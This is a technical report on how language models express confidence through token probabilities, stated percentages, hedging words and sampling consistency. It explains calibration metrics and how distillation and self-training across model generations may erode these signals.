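# Stated confidence and token-probability calibration across successive language models

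## How a language model shows confidence, and how each signal is scored

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. These probabilities are one signal of how much to trust the finished answer, though most users never see them. The other signal is wording in the answer itself, such as "I am 80% sure" or "perhaps". Either signal can help a reader tell sound answers from mistakes if it tends to be lower for wrong answers.

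Developers now train many models partly on the outputs of earlier ones, and these successors pick up phrasing as well as answers. This raises the question of whether a successor that still writes "I am not sure" does so on the questions that it tends to get wrong itself. The phrase could persist without matching the model's errors, or the model's token probabilities could still track its errors after it stops expressing doubt in words, so each signal needs its own definition and score.

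### Four signals in one answer

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Kazakhstan, and it replies, "I am not certain, but I think it is Astana. Confidence: 80%."

*Token confidence* is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its own answer. For an answer made up of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, it is the product $C$ of the probabilities at each step, where each probability depends on the question $x$ and on the tokens already written:

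$$C = P(w_1 \mid x) \times P(w_2 \mid x, w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

If the model splits "Astana" into "Ast" and "ana" and gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.96, their product $C$ is 0.72. The product shrinks as answers grow longer, so researchers often take its $n$-th root, $C^{1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. Here that gives 0.85. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that such choices, including which tokens count as the answer, affect the confidence a study measures.

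*Stated confidence* is the number or category that the model writes, in this case 80%. Software can extract it from the reply and read it as 0.8. The model generates "80%" as it does any other text, by choosing likely tokens, so the number need not match the probabilities it assigned to the tokens in "Astana".

*Hedging words* are phrases that signal doubt, such as "I am not certain" and "I think". They don't include a number, so to score them a researcher must first sort answers into hedged and unhedged, or have people rate how doubtful each one sounds. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense class both hedging and refusals as behavioural signals, and note that these are the signals users actually read and interpret.

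*Sampling consistency* is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. For example, in ten attempts a model might answer "Astana" seven times, "Almaty" twice and "Nur-Sultan" once. Its consistency is 70% if answers are grouped by wording but 80% if they are grouped by meaning, because Astana was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups a model's answers by meaning and studies their distribution. Sampling takes more computing than answering once, since the example above needs ten answers for one estimate.

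The four readings roughly agree in this invented case. They need not, and researchers dispute which of them is better calibrated in real models.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the final answer may then follow almost automatically from the preceding text. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example. A small model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting, and reached a wrong answer. A much larger model, which solves the problem correctly, then scored the small model's text token by token. It penalised the phrases where the reasoning went wrong but not the final answer, which was entirely predictable from the text before it. Token confidence measured only on the last line would miss the error. Sampling consistency is more likely to catch it, because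 each attempt generates new reasoning.

### Calibration and discrimination

To score a numerical signal, a researcher needs to know the confidence given for each answer and whether the answer was right. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy over many answers. If calibration is perfect, 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how consistently right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A signal can have either property without the other, and the common metrics differ in which they measure.

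Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. The researcher sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

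$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and the score reflects both calibration and discrimination. The third metric, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) describe AUROC as unaffected by calibration, because it depends only on the order of the confidences.

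An example with 100 questions shows how much the metrics can differ. Fifty questions are easy, and the model gets 90% of them right. The other fifty are hard, and it gets 30% right, so its overall accuracy is 60%. The table gives the scores for four signals that could accompany these answers.

| Signal | Easy questions | Hard questions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence, well calibrated | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
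| Stated confidence, always 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Stated confidence, always 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Token confidence after drift | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.135 | 0.17 | 0.81 |

The well-calibrated token confidence matches the accuracy in each group, so its ECE is zero. Its AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, which makes 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,575 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 75, and the two tie in 750. Counting each tie as half gives 1,950 out of 2,400, or 0.81. The AUROC is below 1 despite the perfect calibration because all fifty easy answers get the same confidence, even though five of them are wrong.

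A model that answers 60% of questions correctly but always writes 95% is overconfident by 35 points. If it always writes 60% instead, its ECE drops to zero, but the number is useless to anyone deciding which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a signal can push its ECE towards zero by always predicting the overall accuracy. The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards this less. The flat 60% scores 0.24, while the signal that separates easy questions from hard ones scores 0.15.

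In the last row, token confidence has risen to 0.97 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones. The error is 0.07 on the easy half and 0.2 on the hard half, so the ECE is 0.135. Easy questions still get higher confidence than hard ones, so AUROC stays at 0.81. Anyone who compared two generations of models by ECE alone would rate the flat 60% above these drifted probabilities, even though only the drifted probabilities show which answers are riskier.

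This kind of drift can also be corrected. A model turns raw scores into probabilities, and dividing all the scores by one number, the *temperature*, flattens the probabilities if the number is above 1 and sharpens them if it is below 1. *Temperature drift* is a general rise or fall in token confidence that one such rescaling can largely undo. Suppose each of the 100 questions has four options and the model splits the remaining probability evenly among the three it did not choose. A temperature of 1.4 then lowers 0.97 to 0.90 and 0.5 to 0.42, which cuts the ECE from 0.135 to about 0.06. A correction with two adjustable numbers could remove the remaining error. If a signal is 95% for every answer, however, no correction can make it show which answers are more likely to be right.

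ECE depends on how predictions are binned. If the model gave 0.8 to the easy questions and 0.4 to the hard ones, two bins would show an error of 0.1, while a single bin would average both groups to 0.6 and show none. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each, but other groups choose differently, so figures from different studies are not always comparable. AUROC gives a constant signal 0.5, which can seem close to the 0.55 of a weak but real signal. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a stricter ranking score that gives no credit for ties. On the 100 questions, this score would be 0.66 for the token confidence and zero for either flat number. The paper also reports the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy and, unlike ECE, shows the direction of the error.

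### How successors learn from earlier models

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In *text distillation*, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to predict them token by token. This requires no access to the teacher's internals, so it suits developers who can reach the teacher only through a paid interface. However, a single transcript doesn't record the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gave one name a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, the transcript contains only one of the names, though many transcripts of the same question would reveal the probabilities.

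*Probability distillation* hands the student the odds directly. In the notation of Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, the student minimises

$$-\sum_{a \in V} q(a \mid c)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid c)$$

at each position, where $c$ is the text so far, $V$ the vocabulary, $q$ the teacher's probability for a token and $\pi_\theta$ the student's. With the teacher held fixed, the sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Many developers use a variant called reverse KL divergence, which penalises the student for putting probability on tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. The choice can matter for confidence when the student is unable to match the teacher exactly. Song and Zheng illustrate this with a teacher distribution that has two peaks and a student that can form only one: the loss above spreads the student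 over both peaks, and reverse KL gathers it near a single one.

A teacher's transcripts seldom show how to recover from the student's mistakes, so in *on-policy* distillation the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities at each step. *On-policy self-distillation* uses one model as both student and teacher. The model writes an answer, then scores it again after seeing extra information, and training moves the first set of probabilities towards the second. This extra information, called the *privileged context*, is not available when the model is in use. It may be a worked solution, an expert's demonstration or an error message from a failed program.

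Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, measured how much a demonstration can help a model. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct had to choose the correct call to a software tool. It solved 42% of the examples unaided and 100% when each prompt included a suitable demonstration. Zhang and colleagues compare the two conditions to closed-book and open-book exams. Copying confidence from one condition to the other is risky because near-certainty is warranted only when the solution is in the prompt.

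Low cost is a large part of distillation's appeal. Small models are cheaper to run and can work on a user's own hardware, and a teacher's token-by-token scores give far more feedback than ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives a single pass or fail. Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen3 team, whose model scored 74.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point took 17,920 GPU hours and reached 67.6%. Distillation can also combine several specialist models into one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a released model that learned from more than ten teachers in different domains by matching their probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

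Self-distillation is useful to developers who have no stronger model to copy. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) used feedback from failed programs as the privileged context and raised accuracy on competitive programming problems to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for a strong reinforcement learning baseline. Shenfeld and colleagues saw the main benefit as letting a model learn new skills while losing fewer old ones. None of these gains depends on the model's confidence being right. Citing a 2023 study of imitation by Gudibande and colleagues, Thinking Machines warns that a student trained on a teacher's text can pick up the teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy.

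### What would count as erosion

Any loss is measured against the successor's own accuracy. Zhang and colleagues set the target for each question to the share of the model's own attempts that succeed when it is given only the question. If a teacher answers a question correctly nine times in ten and its smaller student six times in ten, a student that copies the teacher's 0.9 exactly is overconfident by 0.3. The questions must also stay the same from one generation to the next, because changing them can change the scores even when the model is the same. On the table's 50 easy questions alone, for example, the well-calibrated token confidence is always 0.9, so its AUROC is 0.5.

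A rise in ECE alone is weak evidence that token probabilities have become less informative. If a temperature fitted on separate questions brings ECE back down and AUROC has not fallen, the probabilities have shifted but still distinguish correct from incorrect answers as well as before. A fall in AUROC is more serious, as is calibration error that remains after rescaling.

Stated confidence becomes less informative when the numbers stop varying with the chance of being right. They may cluster near 100%, or they may keep varying but without any relation to accuracy, which is harder to notice because the output still looks thoughtful. Raising or lowering all the numbers together doesn't help in either case.

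Hedging words should be scored by the difference between the hedging rate on wrong answers and the rate on right ones, reported with the overall rate. The number of hedges alone can hide a loss of calibration. For example, a teacher model might answer 100 questions, get 40 wrong, and hedge only on the 50 hard ones, which include 35 of its wrong answers and 15 of its right ones. A successor with the same accuracy might hedge on a random 50 questions, which would include, on average, 20 of its wrong answers and 30 of its right ones. Both models hedge 50 times, but the successor's hedges no longer indicate which answers are more likely to be wrong.

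Sampling consistency becomes a less informative sign of confidence when a model repeats its wrong answers as steadily as its right ones. Repeated self-training may cause this, so it is worth checking at every generation. A model that has learned more will also vary less, so higher consistency is a bad sign only if accuracy fails to rise with it.

### Early measurements

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. They also showed each model its own answer with the options "True" and "False", and used the probability of "True" as its confidence. When that probability was above 50%, the largest model's answers were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. In another test, they sampled 30 answers to each question,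 used the share that were right as a measure of the model's knowledge, and trained the model to predict that share from the question alone. The predictions were well calibrated on the kind of trivia used in training but often poor on other tasks. A model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow a model's initial training on text. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test spanning 57 subjects, the initial model's probabilities for options A to D closely matched its accuracy. After post-training, the match was significantly worse.

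The same pattern has reappeared in a newer comparison. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* follows Mistral-7B through two stages of post-training. The original model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated when answers were grouped by meaning, but a version then trained on preferences between pairs of answers was significantly miscalibrated. Developers themselves have published little that would extend the GPT-4 comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

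## Theory: what copying can and cannot pass on

Even without figures from developers, we can derive testable predictions about confidence from the mathematics of training. Most follow from the fact that training on text moves the probability of each word towards how often that word appears in similar places. This tends to produce sensible probabilities for answers, but it also makes the student write "certain" as often as the teacher did, however often the student is wrong.

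### Why log loss rewards honest probabilities

When a model learns from text, its penalty at each token is usually the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Take a group of questions that the student cannot tell apart, and suppose the training text answers A to a share $q$ of them and B to the rest. If the student gives A the probability $p$ every time, its average loss is

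$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve is $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero only at $p = q$, so the student's average loss is lowest when it gives A its true frequency. With $q = 0.7$, the average loss is 0.61 at $p = 0.7$, 0.69 at $p = 0.5$ and 1.39 at $p = 0.99$. The loss at 0.99 is high because the loss on each B is then 4.6.

The same holds for any number of options. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, use this identity in a proof:

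$$-\sum_a q(a)\log p(a) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p)$$

Here $H(q)$ is the *entropy* of the text's distribution. It measures how spread out that distribution is, and the student cannot change it. The KL divergence measures how far the student's distribution is from the text's, and is zero only when the two are equal.

However, these frequencies come from the text, which can be wrong. A student trained on a teacher's answers learns to predict the teacher's answers. If the teacher gives the same wrong answer every time, log loss pushes the student's probability for that answer towards 1. The student's predictions are calibrated estimates of the truth only where the teacher is nearly always right.

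Cui and Pei (2026) note in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* that text distillation usually trains on one sampled response per question. The samples average out over many similar questions, so this does not change which student is best. But the loss on any single question is lowest when the student gives all its probability to the sampled response, so a student that fits its training examples too closely no longer spreads its probability across responses as the teacher does.

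### Why self-training need not sharpen a model

Suppose a model trains on answers that it wrote itself. The frequencies in the text then equal the model's own probabilities, which means that the model already sits at the minimum of the loss. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, express this as a statement about gradients, the directions in which training moves a model's parameters $\theta$. For an answer $y$ drawn from the model's own distribution $\pi_\theta$, the expected gradient is

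$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The last step holds because probabilities add up to 1. If a model has two options and gives A a probability of 0.7, training on a sampled A raises A's score in proportion to 0.3, and training on a sampled B lowers it in proportion to 0.7. The model samples A 70% of the time and B 30%, so the average change in A's score is proportional to 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

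This derivation does not depend on whether the model's answers are correct. An overconfident model that trains on its own exact samples has no systematic tendency to become more or less overconfident.

The result applies only to the average update. Sumit and colleagues note that finite samples, the optimiser and the way they parameterise the update all add noise, so they expect some change but no systematic drift. Over many generations, noise can also push a model's probabilities towards 0 or 1. Suppose the first model gives answer A a probability of 0.7, and each later generation sets its probability to the share of As among ten answers from the previous one. Averaged over many such lineages, the probability stays at 0.7, but within each lineage it changes at random, and once it reaches 0 or 1 it stays there because the other answer never appears again. The average of $p(1-p)$, a simple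 measure of spread, shrinks by a tenth per generation, from 0.21 to about 0.07 after ten. With thousands of answers to the same group of questions, this loss would be negligible.

Faster sharpening has to come from some other departure from exact sampling, and *truncated sampling* is a common one. Many developers use a setting called top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95 and discards the rest. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.96, it writes that token every time, and the tokens that share the other 4% never appear at that point in the training text. The next model is therefore sharper, and truncating its output removes more of its uncertainty in turn.

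*Repeated passes* over the same answers make a model more confident in whichever answer it sampled. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.7 on each of 100 questions, and samples A on 70 of them and B on 30. With enough passes, it memorises these answers and gives each a probability near 1. Its average probability for A is still 0.7, but it is now almost certain of every answer it sampled. If A is right for 70 of the questions, and sampling was unrelated to which answer was right, only 58 of the memorised answers are right (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30). In their five-round experiment, Sumit and colleagues attribute most of the sharpening to repetition and the rest to truncation.

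*Selection* changes the frequencies directly. Keeping only the answers a model is most confident in favours confident text, but even a perfect filter for correctness can cause overconfidence. On the same 100 questions, the model correctly answers 49 of the 70 where A is right and 9 of the 30 where B is right. The filter keeps these 58 answers, of which 84% are A. A model trained on them until its probabilities match will give A a probability of 0.84, although A is right only 70% of the time, and a second round raises this to 0.93. The developer can avoid this by sampling until every question has exactly one correct answer, which restores A's share to 70%.

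### Why confidence words behave differently

In a hypothetical example, a student cannot tell a set of questions apart. The right answer is A for 70% of them and B for 30%. The teacher has the solution in its prompt, gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, and always adds the word "certain".

If the student trains on the teacher's text with log loss, its best probability for A is the share of A in that text:

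$$0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.696$$

This is almost exactly the 70% accuracy the student can achieve by answering A. Matching the teacher's probabilities with forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p)$, gives the same result because forward KL differs from the log loss only by a constant.

Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q)$, gives a different one. Let $q_z$ be the teacher's distribution when its prompt contains the solution $z$. The student has no access to $z$ and must use one distribution $p$ for every solution, so its average loss is

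$$\sum_a p(a)\bigl(\log p(a) - \mathbb{E}_z[\log q_z(a)]\bigr)$$

The minimum is at $p(a) \propto \exp\bigl(\mathbb{E}_z[\log q_z(a)]\bigr)$, a weighted geometric mean of the teacher's distributions. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) proves that, for two equally weighted models, the minimum is an ordinary average under forward KL and a geometric one under reverse KL. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) derives the geometric mean for unequal weights. With two options, this means averaging the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and converting back to a probability. The teacher's log-odds for A are 4.595 when A is right and −4.595 when B is, so the average is 0.7 × 4.595 − 0.3 × 4.595 = 1.838. The student's probability for A is therefore 0.86, which is overconfident by 16 points.

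The size of this error depends heavily on how certain the teacher is:

| Teacher's probability for the right answer | Student's probability for A, log loss or forward KL | Student's probability for A, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 0.999 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

When the teacher's confidence is 0.90, reverse KL happens to give a result closer to the true 70% than forward KL does. As the teacher's confidence nears 1, the forward KL result approaches 0.70, while the reverse KL result approaches 1.

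Under either loss, the student writes "certain" every time, even though it is wrong 30% of the time. This is because the teacher gives the word a probability of 1 whichever answer is right, and the ordinary and geometric averages of ones are both 1. Under log loss, the student's token probabilities still reflect the right amount of doubt, but readers who have only the text cannot see them.

A more discriminating teacher, one that marked the student's own answers "certain" when right and "doubtful" when wrong, would help only partly. After answering A, the student would learn to give "certain" a probability of 0.7, which is calibrated. But a model that always writes its most likely word would still write "certain" every time. To express 70% in a single reply, the student needs training text that contains "70%" or an equivalent phrase, and someone has to work out that figure from the student's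 own results.

A teacher that always expresses certainty is also close to real practice. In one set-up that Zhang and colleagues describe, the teacher's prompt includes a model answer that ends with "Confidence: 1.0". The loss covers every token in the reply, including the confidence score, so the student learns the score along with the reasoning.

### When the student knows less than the teacher

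The problem can also arise without hints in the prompt, when the teacher can answer questions that the student can't. Suppose the teacher can answer 80 of 100 questions and hedges on the other 20. The student copies those hedges exactly but can answer only 50 of the 80. Only 62.5% of the student's unhedged answers are then right, compared with all of the teacher's.

The copied hedges are still somewhat informative, because every hedged answer is wrong, but they now mark only 20 of the student's 50 mistakes. If a third model learns from the student, keeps the same hedges and gets 30 questions right, only 37.5% of its unhedged answers are correct.

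These figures assume that the student can recognise the questions on which the teacher hedges. If it cannot, training with log loss makes it hedge on a random fifth of questions, and only half of its unhedged answers are right. Such a student would never hedge if it always wrote the most likely wording.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a version of this argument before the current distillation methods existed, in a 2023 lecture on truthfulness at UC Berkeley. According to The Decoder, he was concerned about fine-tuning a model on correct answers it does not already know. If the training data name the Han Solo spin-off film and the model has never learned the title, it learns to produce an answer without knowing one. Schulman added that the problem also arises when other models write the training data.

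A model can also have more information than its teacher. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, an online essay, describes a model that leaves its extra information unused to match the decisions of the people it imitates. If a successor could answer half of the 20 questions on which its teacher hedged, copying the teacher would make it hedge needlessly on those ten. This is usually less harmful than false confidence, but it also makes hedges an unreliable sign of error.

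Thinking Machines' warning about copied style is based on *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but training on a broad mix of conversations did not improve the models' scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine-learning method as confidently as ChatGPT and in the same layout, but got the content completely wrong.

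The study supports only part of the argument because it did not measure calibration or count hedges. It also shows a way to narrow the gap, since training on about 6,000 examples in the style of Natural Questions significantly improved accuracy on that test. When distillation passes on the missing knowledge as well as the tone, the teacher's confidence suits the student better.

Copied hedges also can't be better than the teacher's. Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech argues that post-training often penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error, which rewards confident guessing. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala proposes scoring uncertainty at zero and errors below zero. If the teacher in the example had stopped hedging altogether, the student would give 100 unhedged answers and be right on 50.

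### Three propositions about privileged context

The same mismatch arises between two copies of one model when only one has a solution in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues analyse this case in three propositions. Let $X$ be the question, $Z$ the privileged context and $R$ the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The probability of a right answer is $\mu(X) = P(R=1 \mid X)$ given the question alone, and $\mu_T(X,Z) = P(R=1 \mid X,Z)$ given the context as well.

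Their *non-identifiability* proposition is that no function of the question alone can equal $\mu_T$ if the context carries any further information about success. The best guess under squared error is $\mu(X)$, which still has an average error of $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_T \mid X)]$. For example, if two equally likely contexts give success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the best guess is 0.6 and the squared error is 0.09. The student cannot reproduce the teacher's confidence in each context, but 0.6 is the student's own success rate, so a student that learned this average would be calibrated. Overconfidence must therefore have another cause.

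The proposition on *optimism* shows how a student can be overconfident even if it learns perfectly. Developers choose contexts that help, such as correct solutions and successful attempts, so the average of $\mu_T$ over the contexts used in training, which the student learns as its confidence, exceeds $\mu(X)$. The proposition assumes that contexts never lower the expected success rate and raise it for some questions, and the proof then only averages over questions. How much the result matters therefore depends on how much the contexts help in practice.

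Hossain and colleagues cut off Qwen3-1.7B's attempts at mathematics problems and let the model continue with or without the reference solution. Where the original attempt had failed, the model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. Where the attempt had succeeded, the rates were 99% and 95%. If a student without the solution took its confidence from the success rates of a teacher that has it, that confidence would be 40 points too high where the student tends to fail and 4 points too high where it tends to succeed. The difference between the two groups would shrink from 58 points to 22, so the student's confidence would also separate right answers from wrong ones less clearly. The solution helped less on failed attempts in the 4-billion-parameter model, adding 17 points. A student that improves in training also closes part of the gap between its confidence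 and its success rate.

The remaining proposition, on *entropy collapse*, concerns the spread of the model's answers. Writing $A$ for the reasoning and answer together, Zhang and colleagues start from the identity

$$H(A \mid X) = H(A \mid X,Z) + I(A;Z \mid X)$$

where the last term, the *mutual information*, is how much the context reveals about the answer. If it is positive, the teacher's distribution is on average less spread out than the distribution given the question alone. They then argue that reverse KL forces the student to match this sharpness without the evidence behind it.

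### Does the student's entropy have to fall?

The identity holds for any loss, but it describes only the teacher. The conclusion about the student depends on how training combines the teacher's distributions, and it is false under forward KL. Hossain and colleagues prove that the best student under forward KL is the average of those distributions, and that its entropy is at least as high as the teacher's average entropy. In the invented case with answers A and B, the teacher's entropy is 0.06 and the forward-KL student's is 0.61. The difference is the mutual information, a loss that training cannot remove.

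Developers use both losses. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) notes that two leading self-distillation methods differ in this respect, with Zhao and colleagues using forward KL and Shenfeld and colleagues using reverse KL. Zhang and colleagues' argument about sharpening concerns reverse KL.

Even there, reverse KL only tends to make the student more certain than forward KL does. In the invented case, the reverse-KL student has an entropy of 0.40, lower than the forward-KL student's but still far above the teacher's. If A and B were right equally often, the log-odds would cancel and both losses would leave the student at 0.5. *DemoPSD* (2026) favors a geometric mixture partly because an ordinary average of distributions with different peaks can be too diffuse. But reverse KL can also make the student less certain. Suppose there are two equally likely solutions,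 and the teacher gives options A, B and C probabilities of 0.89, 0.01 and 0.10 under one and 0.01, 0.89 and 0.10 under the other. Forward KL gives the student the ordinary average, which is 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, while reverse KL gives it the normalized geometric mean, which is about a third for each option. The geometric mean favors C more than the ordinary average does because one solution nearly rules out A and the other nearly rules out B, but neither nearly rules out C.

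*PAST* (2026) constructs a more extreme case. A student writes a string of random bits, and a checker accepts it only if all the bits are the same, which for ten bits happens about 0.2% of the time. The teacher sees the last bit of the student's string and writes that bit at every position, so it always succeeds. The student cannot tell at any position which bit the teacher will choose. Averaged over the possible last bits, the teacher gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each, as the student already does, so exact forward KL produces no update. The student's entropy therefore does not fall, even though the context is highly informative and the teacher has no entropy.

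Measurements from real training are consistent with this but hard to interpret. In Hossain and colleagues' runs with a version of forward KL, the student's entropy rose from 0.40 to 0.70 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 0.35 to 0.69 for the 4-billion one. But their loss capped each token's contribution, which removed over 90% of the pull towards tokens that the teacher preferred. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's entropy also rose, from 0.25 to 0.49, in a variant that trained on successful attempts and left out the written solution. So something other than privileged information must explain part of the rise, possibly the cap.

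Overconfident wording does not depend on sharpened probabilities. The student in the invented case writes "certain" with a token probability of 0.70 because the teacher's text always includes the word. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that a student turns its sharpened probabilities into a high stated confidence.

### Predictions for each signal

The table lists the predicted effect of each kind of copying if training nearly minimizes its loss. For short answers, sampling consistency should follow token confidence, because repeated answers are draws from the same probabilities. It would count against these predictions if a model trained once on many of its own exact samples showed steady sharpening, or if a student's copied hedges matched its own errors when its knowledge differed from the teacher's.

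| Kind of copying | Token confidence | Sampling consistency | Stated confidence and hedging words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training, exact samples, one pass | No systematic drift; existing miscalibration remains | No systematic drift | Same wording at the same rate, even if accuracy changes |
| Self-training with truncation, repeated passes or selection by confidence | Rises; rescaling may correct part of the change | Rises without a matching gain in accuracy | Common phrases crowd out rare ones, so occasional hedges disappear |
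| Text distillation from a teacher that knows more | Reflects how predictable the teacher's answers are; too high if the student memorises single responses | Follows token confidence | Fits the teacher's accuracy, so too confident where the student knows less |
| Probability distillation from the same teacher | Similar under forward KL, with less sampling noise; often higher under reverse KL | Follows token confidence | Same as for text distillation |
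| Self-distillation with privileged context, forward KL | Spreads over the answers that fit the question; entropy may rise | Steady or lower | Close to a constant "certain" |
| Self-distillation with privileged context, reverse KL | Often too high, especially if the teacher is nearly certain | Often higher | Close to a constant "certain" |

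## Measurements on single models: are the two signals separate?

These predictions assume that token confidence and stated confidence can change separately. If a model simply wrote out its token confidence as a percentage, a successor could not lose one signal and keep the other. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that either signal can be well calibrated while the other is not. Some researchers have compared the two signals over thousands of answers, and others have traced how a model produces the percentage it states.

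### Which signal is better?

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was usually the better calibrated of the two signals in models tuned on human feedback. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat on trivia, science questions and questions about common misconceptions. When GPT-4 gave an answer and a probability together, its ECE on trivia was 0.024, compared with 0.078 for the baseline. On science questions the figures were 0.201 and 0.219, but asking for four guesses, each with a probability, cut the ECE of stated confidence to 0.056.

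The baseline was sampling consistency over ten replies to each question, not token confidence, because token probabilities were not available for many of the models. The Claude models ran with a top-p setting of 0.7, which can make a model look more consistent than sampling from its full probabilities would.

Stated confidence had less of an advantage at ranking answers. Tian and colleagues measured a model's accuracy on the answers it was most confident in, averaged over every possible cut-off. On trivia, sampling consistency scored higher than a single stated probability, at 0.950 versus 0.937 for GPT-4 and 0.915 versus 0.839 for Claude 1. On the misconception questions, GPT-4's stated confidence scored higher, at 0.622 versus 0.462.

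Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, reached the opposite conclusion after testing four models on questions taken from Google searches. Each model answered and then wrote "certain" or "uncertain". The researchers converted token confidence into the same two labels, using a threshold chosen on a fifth of the questions. For Llama 2, the token-based label matched the correctness of the answer 73% of the time, and the written label 45%.

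However, Llama 2 answered only 30% of the questions correctly, so labelling every answer "uncertain" would have matched correctness about 70% of the time. The tuned threshold nearly did this, labelling 88% of answers uncertain. The evidence from ChatGPT is stronger. Its token-based labels matched correctness 67% of the time, compared with 58% for labelling every answer uncertain and 53% for its written labels.

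AUROC needs no threshold, so it is a fairer way to compare the two signals. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, gave nine models 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and from 0.70 to 0.87 for the probability of the chosen letter, which had the higher AUROC in every model. The models mostly stated their confidence as multiples of five above 80, so many right and wrong answers had the same stated confidence. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a similar result for models trained with reinforcement learning, whose stated confidence was usually worse than their token probabilities.

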